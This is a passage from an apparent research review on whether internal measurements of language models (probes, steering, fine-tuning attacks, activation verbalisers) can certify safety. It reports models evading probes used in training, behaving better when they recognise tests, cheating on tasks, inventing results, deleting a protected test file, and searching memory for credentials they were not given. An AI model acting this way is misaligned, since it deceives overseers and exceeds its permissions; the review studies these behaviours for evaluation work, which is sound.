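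If every model eventually fails, testing only whether tampering can succeed does not distinguish good safety training from bad. Measuring the effort required is more informative, which is why Jiang and colleagues counted fine-tuning steps. But the count depends on how hard the tester tries. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best withstand several hundred.

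Users of a model offered only through a chat service cannot edit its activations or weights, so an intervention test is relevant to that model only if it also indicates how the model would respond to prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering results and prompt results are connected, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering.

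On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore rarely underestimated how much knowledge prompts could recover. Gentler interventions, such as changing activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which versions were more vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to those from known prompt attacks also improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

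The 65 models provide weaker support than their number might suggest. Almost all were checkpoints from eight training runs, one for each removal method, so they were far from independent. All came from one original model, and the task was removing knowledge, which is different from teaching refusal. When Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine models tuned for refusal or compliance, fine-tuning still tended to be a stronger attack than the prompts, but they found no clear evidence that tampering success correlated reliably with the success of the same prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate well with that of a separate commercial attack that worked over several turns of conversation. Nine models are too few to show whether a model that resists tampering will also resist jailbreaks.

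The implications of a failed intervention test therefore depend on whether users can access the model's weights. If anyone can download them, a user could make the same change the tester made. If users can only reach the model through a chat service, the failure shows that a small internal change can produce harmful behaviour, but not that there is a prompt that will cause that change.

### When the measurement is also a training target

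So far, the internal measurements have served only as checks. A developer could also use them in training, for example by rewarding a model whenever a probe's harm score falls. The score might then fall for reasons unrelated to safety. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained model that often replied rudely to toxic comments. They trained probes to recognise toxic replies from the model's activations. They generated five replies to each of 10,000 comments and used preference training to favour the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from an ordinary text classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and ten probes together in a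 third.

The researchers kept two probes out of training and applied them to the finished model. They then trained two new probes on the finished model's activations to see whether toxicity was still readable in some other direction. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Source of the training scores | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
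|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes worked better on models trained with probe scores than on the model trained with a text classifier, contrary to the usual worry. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores favours keeping the distinction that the probes detect. But they ran each version only once, describe the results as noisy, and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, too few to distinguish 11% from 15%. If the result for the text classifier holds up, a probe can also lose accuracy when nobody has trained against it. A checker should therefore revalidate a probe after any substantial training.

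In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising activations that a probe scored as toxic. The penalty reduced toxic replies only slightly, from 38% to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the model trained without the penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still about as easy to detect as before, but along a slightly different direction in the activations. Other studies that Wehner and Fritz summarise found that models can learn to evade probes used in training, but whether they do depends on the type of probe and the training set-up.

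AUC may also understate the problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose training lowers a probe's scores from 0.9 to 0.4 for toxic replies and from 0.2 to 0.1 for harmless ones. The AUC stays at 1, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 goes from catching every toxic reply to catching none. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered their probes' scores similarly, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

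A held-out probe tests whether training affected only the probes it used. Wehner and Fritz's probes were fairly distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, but they all shared one layer and one source of labels. A retrained probe tests whether the information is still present in that layer in linear form. Neither test shows that the model is safe. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether their training had removed the toxic processing or left it in place and only made the replies more polite. For refusal training, a successful retrained harmfulness probe is even weaker evidence of safety, because such probes already work on pretrained models.

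Methods that train representations directly make this problem worse. If a developer trains a model to move its activations on harmful requests away from the original model's, and a checker then measures that distance, a large distance shows that the training achieved its immediate aim. It isn't independent evidence that the model is safer, because the model was trained to produce it. The same circularity would arise if a checker assessed HARC, which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, by measuring how well they are coupled.

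Circuit breakers, which belong to this group of methods, show why a separate test is necessary. In Che and colleagues' experiment, representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker technique, scored best overall of eight methods for removing biology knowledge. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 70% to 26%, close to guessing, and the best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%. Tampering with the model brought it back to 66%. An internal check could therefore have correctly confirmed that the activations were rerouted even though the knowledge was still in the model.

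Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, a hardening method that extends circuit breakers by training representations of different kinds of request apart. After the worst attack, the CRL model scored 0.87 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 for ordinary Llama-3-8B. It did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35. CRL may therefore protect against accidental damage even though it hardly helps against a determined attacker. Measuring how far CRL separates the representations could not reveal this difference.

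Developers can also tune a defence to pass an intervention test. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist one fixed, weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after weak attacks of the same kind from 0.56 to 0.07. But after full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence setting they tried.

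## How do AI developers use internal evidence before release?

Anyone can download an open model and examine its internals, but usually only the developer can do this with the largest commercial models. Outsiders rely on the system card, a report on capabilities and safety that the developer publishes with a new model. Since September 2025, Anthropic has included analyses of model internals in several of its system cards. These analyses deal less with refusals than with whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, which is hard to determine with behavioural tests.

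### Claude Sonnet 4.5: better behaved, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. During post-training, the model increasingly wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding those transcripts and counting the rest would work only if the model always mentioned a test when it recognised one.

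To find out what training had changed, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer of one snapshot of the model saved during post-training. They checked that the autoencoder described other snapshots about equally well, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. For each set of prompts, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had grown.

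Some of the prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Several of the ten features that grew most on these prompts related to fakery, such as one that responds to false statements and made-up terms. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents and changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, though mostly in response to the chat's formatting. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the growth there.

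This growth doesn't mean that the model became better at recognising tests. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models directly whether they were being tested, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising it. Anthropic interprets the growth as an ability that existed near the start of post-training and then became more prominent. Other features shrank, including one for harmful AI characters with a mystical tone, which suggests that behaviour really improved. The comparison of features therefore fits both explanations.

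The researchers also compared the models' scores for the next token. They exaggerated the difference between two versions with the formula

amplified score = new + α(new − old).

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference from the old one. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. The scores therefore contained traces of recognition even when the text didn't mention a test.

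### Suppressing the recognition

Developers can test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test by suppressing that recognition. The bad behaviour should return if so, but little should change if the model has learned to behave.

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent recognition. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each direction in turn and reran the tests.

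| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour of the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less than the original steering had and never caused misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model.

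Anthropic concludes that recognition explains some but not all of the improvement over earlier models. The share seems to differ greatly between tests. On research sabotage, nearly all of the improvement over Sonnet 4 remained. On the honeypots, the most effective direction brought misbehaviour back up to 8% or 9%, which is too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to distinguish with 100 prompts. These honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model could have learned to recognise them.

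The true effect could be larger than these figures, because suppression was probably incomplete and a model with no sign that it was in a test might behave worse. It could also be smaller, because a direction may represent more than recognition of a test. If it also represents something like ethical caution, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour for a different reason. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the paired prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get visible effects without garbled text. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual written deliberation, possibly because steering had impaired its reasoning.

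Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested raised misbehaviour more in the earlier snapshot than in the final model, and in some cases the snapshot misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have added good behaviour that depends less on recognising a test, which is some evidence that the model really did learn to behave.

Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that it normally does. To check whether it does, the researchers collected ten answers from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Their predictions were even weaker when based on activations from the prompts alone. The final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough other answers for this analysis, so the result comes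 from a version that Anthropic did not release.

Anthropic nevertheless recommends that "white-box audits become a standard component of pre-release safety evaluations". The experiment supports using such audits to find out how much a behavioural result depends on the model recognising the test. It gives much less support for judging a model, or a single answer, by how strongly these features activate.

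### Claude Mythos Preview: changes that are hard to trace

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity abilities, not because of anything in its activations. The model's *System Card* (2026) compares the final model with the pretrained one, which the Sonnet 4.5 analysis did not do. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained version had done something wrong, cut them off just before the act, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue from there.

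Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Much of the misbehaviour was therefore already likely before post-training. However, the transcripts were chosen because a post-trained version had misbehaved in them, which could inflate the final model's rates. They may also contain subtle misconduct before the point where they were cut off, which could inflate the pretrained model's rates because a pretrained model tends to continue whatever it is given.

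The researchers then tried to trace these changes to particular representations and mostly failed. The effect of steering along a given feature often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relation between how much a feature's activation had shifted and how strongly the feature influenced behaviour. In some cases a plain text search worked better, turning up training data that had directly reinforced the unwanted behaviour.

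In its earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reasoned that because a feature for fake content had grown during training and suppressing it caused misbehaviour, its growth was probably part of the reason the model behaved better. This assumes that the feature had much the same effect throughout training, which may not be true. Labunets found a related problem in a small open model, where the refusal direction stayed nearly constant while its influence grew. To explain a change in behaviour, a checker has to repeat the interventions at each stage of training, as well as record how active each feature is.

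Even within one version, a feature's effect can depend on how strongly the checker suppresses or amplifies it. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made the model work on the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the same feature also stopped the search, because the model refused to continue. In other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, but strong amplification made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and its wrongness, so a test at only one strength could easily mislead.

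### How often does a model recognise a test?

For Mythos Preview, the researchers also estimated how often this happens in automated audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario with the model being tested. They first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Then, just before each of the tested model's turns, they applied an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe the content of an activation in words.

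In 7.6% of turns, the verbaliser's description or the model's own text showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from coding work inside Anthropic. Only seven (0.3%) showed hidden awareness, so the verbaliser's descriptions don't indicate test awareness in every setting. But coding is much less dramatic than a typical audit scenario, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes situations.

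The verbaliser can also invent details. A separate probe, built from prompts that announce a test and similar ones that don't, agreed with it only weakly. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser described a grader at about 10% of tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and attributes the disagreement to the autoencoder's limits. That may be right, but it is a judgement, because there is no known correct answer to check either tool against.

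Suppressing recognition in an early version of Mythos Preview again had a moderate effect. The model helped more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less often overall than two earlier Claude models did without it.

Anthropic also used features to monitor training. It sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature for a concept such as deception was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. People reviewed the most worrying groups after automatic sorting. The company never used these activations as a direct training signal, which avoids the most obvious way of teaching a model to evade its monitor. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, so there is still some weaker pressure on the model to evade it.

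### From features to descriptions in words

Later system cards rely more on tools that turn activations into text. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, and that it internally represented those actions as transgressive while taking them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the internal analysis in a chapter on whether the rest of the alignment assessment can be trusted. A Claude model read transcripts alongside descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that explains activations in words, and looked for places where the two differed.

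In one example, a model that had no way to run code during a coding session wrote that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The descriptions at those words indicated that it had never run anything and was inventing the result. A behavioural check could also have caught the false statement, since the transcript contains no runs, but the descriptions suggest that it was not an innocent mistake.

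In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model thought the situation was fake and designed to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. If a model complies because it thinks the request is an exercise, its compliance rate in testing may overstate how often it would help a real criminal. The model might also help anyone who makes a real request look like an exercise.

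The card doesn't report how often these patterns occur, and readers can't estimate it from the evidence. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, and the researchers chose ones that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Choosing flagged transcripts is a sensible way to investigate known problems, but it doesn't show how often a model hides something in transcripts that look fine. Anthropic says the patterns match those in earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment.

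### Claude Fable 5.2: more recognition, but with what effect?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the latest release is a single underlying model under two names, each with different safeguards. An analysis of one's activations should therefore largely carry over to the other, even where the safeguards make their answers differ.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model scored 43% of the new model's audit transcripts at 6 or more out of 10 for recognition of tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the internal descriptions connect the recognition to a concrete choice by the model.

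The 43% counts whole transcripts, while the 7.6% for Mythos Preview counts single turns, so the difference doesn't mean that recognition has multiplied since Mythos Preview. If 7.6% of turns showed recognition at random, about 42% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. The two measurements also use different tools and criteria.

cheema objects that the card contains little or nothing on how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap, because the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview were what made their figures useful. A model could recognise every test and behave the same regardless, and Anthropic's stated aim is for its models to do so.

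A small behavioural experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 doesn't always meet that aim. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single environment and the tester picked the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

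The experiment needs no access to the model's internals, but it only shows what happens when someone adds a cue. To learn what the model would do if it stopped noticing the cues already present, a tester has to make the scenario more realistic or suppress the recognition inside the model.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's closest disclosure is its report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. This is evidence about a model's outputs, not its activations, but it affects how much internal evidence is needed, because a monitor that reads only the text will miss more if less of the model's reasoning appears there. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing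 out its reasoning.

The published evidence on whether Meta's Muse Spark recognises tests is also behavioural. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark mentioned tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and that it named Apollo in its reasoning. Counting such mentions misses recognition that a model doesn't write down, which made up most of the recognition the verbaliser found in Mythos Preview.

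In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks practical problems in making advanced AI go well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress by experiment. By that standard, a probe that finds something interesting should also do a job better or more cheaply than the alternatives. The probes in Guan and colleagues' comparison were cheaper than the alternatives but not more accurate.

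A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to seek a full account of how a model works, and now favours research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's output and finding its causes. Anthropic already monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. But the team, which has every reason to think well of these tools, does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them as a pass mark would require more confidence in them than the team has.

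### What outsiders could reproduce

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its internal experiments on Claude without the company's help, because they would need the weights, training snapshots, sparse autoencoders and, for some results, the scenarios. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. It does not evaluate the models.

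Other researchers can copy these methods more easily than they can reproduce the results. The Sonnet 4.5 card lists all four pairs of prompts used to compute its difference vectors, so anyone could build the same kind of vector in an open model, suppress it and compare the effect with that of suppressing random directions. The formula for exaggerating the difference between two models needs only their next-token scores, provided both models use the same tokens.

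Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a linear map that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They present the work as preliminary, but they released the code, the fitted lenses and an online demonstration on an open Qwen model, so outsiders can check whether the lens works as reported. A successful check on Qwen would support the method but would not confirm any particular reading of Claude's activations.

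Outsiders can most easily check the behavioural findings on released models. Anyone with access to Fable 5.2 could repeat the test with the added line about a benchmark, if they can pay for enough runs and build a similar task. Outsiders cannot access the pretrained version of Mythos Preview or the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, so they have to take on trust the comparisons that best show what training changed.

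## Could an internal measurement serve as a certification criterion?

Anthropic uses internal evidence case by case, to interpret its test results. A certifier has a harder job, because it must give a yes-or-no verdict that strangers will rely on, often about a model it did not build. No current internal measurement is good enough to determine that verdict alone. Some could still serve narrower purposes, such as flagging models for closer study or checking that a copy matches a model someone has already tested.

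### What a criterion needs

Six industries in the UK use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write them. It advises regulators to turn soft guidelines into hard standards where possible, and to spell out the safety argument behind each standard. One of its examples is from aviation, where a navigation system has to estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles at a stated reliability.

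An internal measurement would need seven things before a regulator could use it in the same way:

- a defined property, such as "refusals survive a push of 6% at any middle layer", since nobody can measure "the model is aligned"
- evidence that models which fail the measurement do more harm than models which pass
- a threshold that someone set on other models before seeing the candidate
- known rates of false passes and false alarms
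- repeatability, so that another tester with similar prompts reaches the same verdict
- resistance to developers who train for the test
- enough access for an independent tester to run it

The table applies these requirements to the main methods. "Robustness tests" here means steering, optimised changes to activations, and harmful fine-tuning.

| Requirement | Probes | Similarity scores | Patching | Robustness tests |
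|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined property | Whether harm or refusal is readable | How far activations moved | Whether chosen activations cause refusal | Whether refusals survive a stated disturbance |
| Link to harm | Weak for harmfulness, better for refusal | Weak | Moderate, on the prompts tested | Strong for open weights, uncertain for chat services |
| Threshold from other models | Tried, but transfers poorly | None | None | None that works across model families |
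| Known error rates | Rough, for one scanner | None | None | None |
| Repeatability | Varies with the prompts | Poor with few prompts | Varies with the prompts | Varies with the tester's effort |
| Resistance to training | Mixed | Poor where distance is a training target | No direct evidence | Better, but developers can tune for weak attacks |
| Access needed | Activations | Activations from both versions | Permission to change activations | Permission to change activations or weights |

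The most important requirement for a certification measurement is a link to harm, because careful statistics can't correct for measuring the wrong thing. Similarity scores have the weakest link, since safety training, arithmetic training and damage to the model can all produce the same score. Harmfulness probes are little better, because they already work on pretrained models, before any safety training. Patching gives more information about causes, but the components that produce refusal differ between training methods, so a certifier would struggle to write one rule for every model.

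Robustness tests come closest to a usable criterion. If anyone can download a model's weights, a finding that the model complies with harmful requests after five steps of fine-tuning describes something a user could do. A rule might require the tester to fine-tune the model for 50 steps on harmful examples, discard any run that reduces its general ability by more than 10%, and fail the model if it then complies with more than 20% of new harmful requests. But no published study supports those numbers. Every model in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would fail under a strong enough attack, and a developer could tune a defence to pass a weak one.

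A certifier can measure how well an internal criterion withstands training instead of assuming that it does. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a developer can fine-tune a model to evade the tool that inspects it. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which researchers optimised models against internal monitors, and the models evaded the monitors while behaving safely. Any internal criterion should therefore come with a figure for how much training is needed to defeat it.

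### The scanner's error rates

Messenger's scanner has a published pass threshold and results for 14 models, which is enough for a rough estimate of its errors. If a model counts as unsafe when it complied with at least 75% of the harmful requests, eight of the 14 are unsafe. Two of those eight, the altered Gemma and DarkIdol, passed on their harmful-content scores, giving a false-pass rate of 25% (95% interval roughly 3% to 65%).

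The six other models complied with 57% or fewer of the requests, and all of them passed. There were no false alarms, but with only six models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 46%. Calling all six "safe" is also generous, since two of them complied with more than half.

These figures probably overstate the scanner's performance, because Messenger set the thresholds on the same 14 models. Messenger also chose the models to cover different sizes, families and kinds of modification, so they aren't a random sample.

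A buyer wants to know something slightly different, which is how many of the models that pass are unsafe. Let u be the unsafe share of the models submitted, f the share of unsafe models that pass, and s the share of safe models that pass. The unsafe share of passes is then

u f / (u f + (1 − u) s).

If every safe model passes, s is 1. The table shows the result for the estimated false-pass rate and for both ends of its interval.

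| Unsafe share of submissions | 3% of unsafe models pass | 25% pass | 65% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 20% | 39% |

With a false-pass rate of 25%, one in 37 passing models is unsafe when 10% of submissions are unsafe, and one in five when half are. A scan that looks adequate for models from established developers could therefore be nearly useless for a public website full of altered copies. The certifier has to know who is submitting models to judge how likely a passing model is to be safe.

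Submitters can also modify a model that fails and try again. If each version of an unsafe model had an independent 25% chance of passing, four attempts would give a 68% chance of at least one pass. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the figure is only a guide. Messenger found that scanning the same model twice gives identical results, so simply resubmitting it wouldn't help. But a new set of prompts or a small change to the weights can move a score across the pass line.

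### How many test models would be enough?

Suppose a certifier wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of unsafe models pass. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance that n unsafe models would all fail would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the certifier needs to test 59 unsafe models with no false passes. If one model passes, the number needed rises to 93. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 models with no false passes.

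The calculation assumes that the test models are independent. A certifier would learn little more from fifty-nine copies of Llama edited with the same script than from one. The test models also need to resemble the models people will submit, including those that someone built to pass.

Estimating a test's error rate is achievable for altered open models, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of them. It is much harder for models with hidden weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues built three such models, all with the same recipe, and their intervention tests distinguished all three from the originals. Three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 71%, so the most relevant kind of test has the least evidence about its errors.

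Clymer and colleagues describe a testbed for producing more cases. An evaluator trains two models, one that behaves well throughout and one that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs. The developer then has to tell them apart by their internals, using only inputs on which the two behave the same. Guessing would give five right answers out of five only 3% of the time, so even a short trial can show that a method is better than guessing. But five out of five is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 55%, which is far too low for certification.

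Clymer and colleagues rate testbeds as practical now but only moderately strong, because they depend on an analogy. A weakness that an evaluator deliberately trains into a model may look different internally from one that arises by accident. This objection also applies to Jiang and colleagues' models, and building more test models of the same kind wouldn't answer it.

### Sole gate, veto or tamper check

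The scanner's results rule it out as the sole certification criterion. Messenger reaches the same conclusion and recommends using the scan for quick triage, then testing the behaviour of every model that passes. The other methods are less ready to serve as criteria because none has a general threshold or a measured error rate.

More modestly, an internal check could serve as a veto on models that have already passed the behavioural tests. This only helps if the check catches unsafe models that those tests miss. It would have caught none of Messenger's 14 models this way, because a behavioural test with a limit anywhere between 57% and 75% rejects the eight unsafe models, and the scan passes the other six.

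Adding an internal check to a behavioural test helps only if it catches unsafe models that the behavioural test misses. Suppose the behavioural test misses 20% of unsafe models and the internal check misses 25%. If their errors are independent, only 5% pass both. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioural test misses, 20% still pass both. Jiang and colleagues' models show both possibilities, since the fixed probe gave the same verdict as the behavioural tests and the interventions gave a different one. For an audit that already includes behavioural tests, Jiang and colleagues recommend adding harmful fine-tuning, limited activation attacks with random controls, and steering at several middle layers.

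A veto also produces false alarms, and these could easily outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 1% of the models that pass behavioural testing have a hidden weakness, and an intervention test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 8 correctly and 99 wrongly. Rejecting all 107 would be hard to defend, so it makes more sense for a flag to trigger a closer investigation.

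Such a flag would fit naturally into the "risk cases" that Clymer and colleagues propose. An independent team would argue that the system is dangerous, the developer would argue that it is safe, and the regulator would decide after hearing both. An alarming internal result could support the independent team's argument without settling the matter. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke a certificate if new evidence undermines it.

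The third role is a tamper check, which determines only whether a copy is close enough to an already tested reference model. When the copy should be identical, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) is enough. But as Messenger points out, a hash also changes when someone compresses the model or converts it to another format. An internal comparison is useful for checking these legitimate variants.

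This role fits the requirements best. The property is well defined, and the certifier can measure error rates by making its own altered copies, compressed copies and harmless fine-tunes of the reference model. Errors also do less harm, because a copy that fails can go back for behavioural testing. Buyers can check a copy without downloading the reference model, because a baseline file for Messenger's scanner takes up about 50 kilobytes.

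The existing tool isn't ready for certification because the altered Gemma falls within the tool's stated limits and nobody knows how many harmless fine-tunes it would reject. The baseline has to come from a trusted source and from the same model family. Publishing it gives an attacker a target to match. A match also doesn't show whether the reference model was safe.

### What access to the inside adds

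There is a case for using internal evidence even without a pass mark. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mainly argues that an auditor who sees only outputs can find failures but can't show that there are none. White-box access lets the auditor search for failures more efficiently, attack the activations directly, and fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. The paper argues that this helps even when users will see only the model's outputs. Che and colleagues' biology experiment partly supports this, since fine-tuning rarely underestimated how much knowledge prompts could recover.

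Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could check its answers for bias. The auditor would have stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because a model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent.

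The logic is sound, but it is hard to apply to refusals, because a safe model needs to recognise harmful requests. Even in the sycophancy example, the auditor could only say that the classifiers tried so far had failed to detect the user's politics. The model might still represent the user's politics in a form that those classifiers can't detect.

Clymer and colleagues are also cautious, rating arguments from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as weak to moderate in practicality. When such an argument claims that a model isn't faking good behaviour, they rate its maximum strength as moderate, so it needs support from other arguments. Their main worry is that the tools lack the resolution to rule out harmful reasoning. These ratings are the judgement of four authors in March 2024, and the tools have improved since, but Lindsey's caution about Anthropic's own tools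 suggests that they still have this limitation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends behavioural audits and treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over probes, whose relation to behaviour is always open to question. But the guarantee is too strong for models that recognise tests. Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told that it was in a benchmark, so a model's behaviour in testing may differ from its behaviour with users.

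Experiments can partly settle how much access an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and their access to a model's internals. One task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and access to further layers added little. More access didn't always help auditors detect kinds of lie that were missing from their training.

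The results differed for two other tasks, both on small classifiers. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. A certifier has reason to worry about such swaps because it may have to rely on the developer's servers to return unaltered results.

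None of these tasks involved refusals, and Goyal and colleagues point out that better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. Still, the lie-detection result suggests that a tester may need only one layer's activations to run a probe, which is much less access than the full weights. Patching and fine-tuning require more than those activations.

Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own code on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. They say this allows every white-box technique they list except copying the model, but admit that building a flexible and secure interface is an unsolved problem. Developers could instead host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do for the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors.

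According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers' access to model internals is "currently highly limited" and depends on the developer's discretion. Time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It would be hard in that time to survey many layers with random controls and repeat the survey on a reference model.

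### A safe model is not yet a safe product

Even a perfect measurement of a model would leave out the product around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Measuring M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant.

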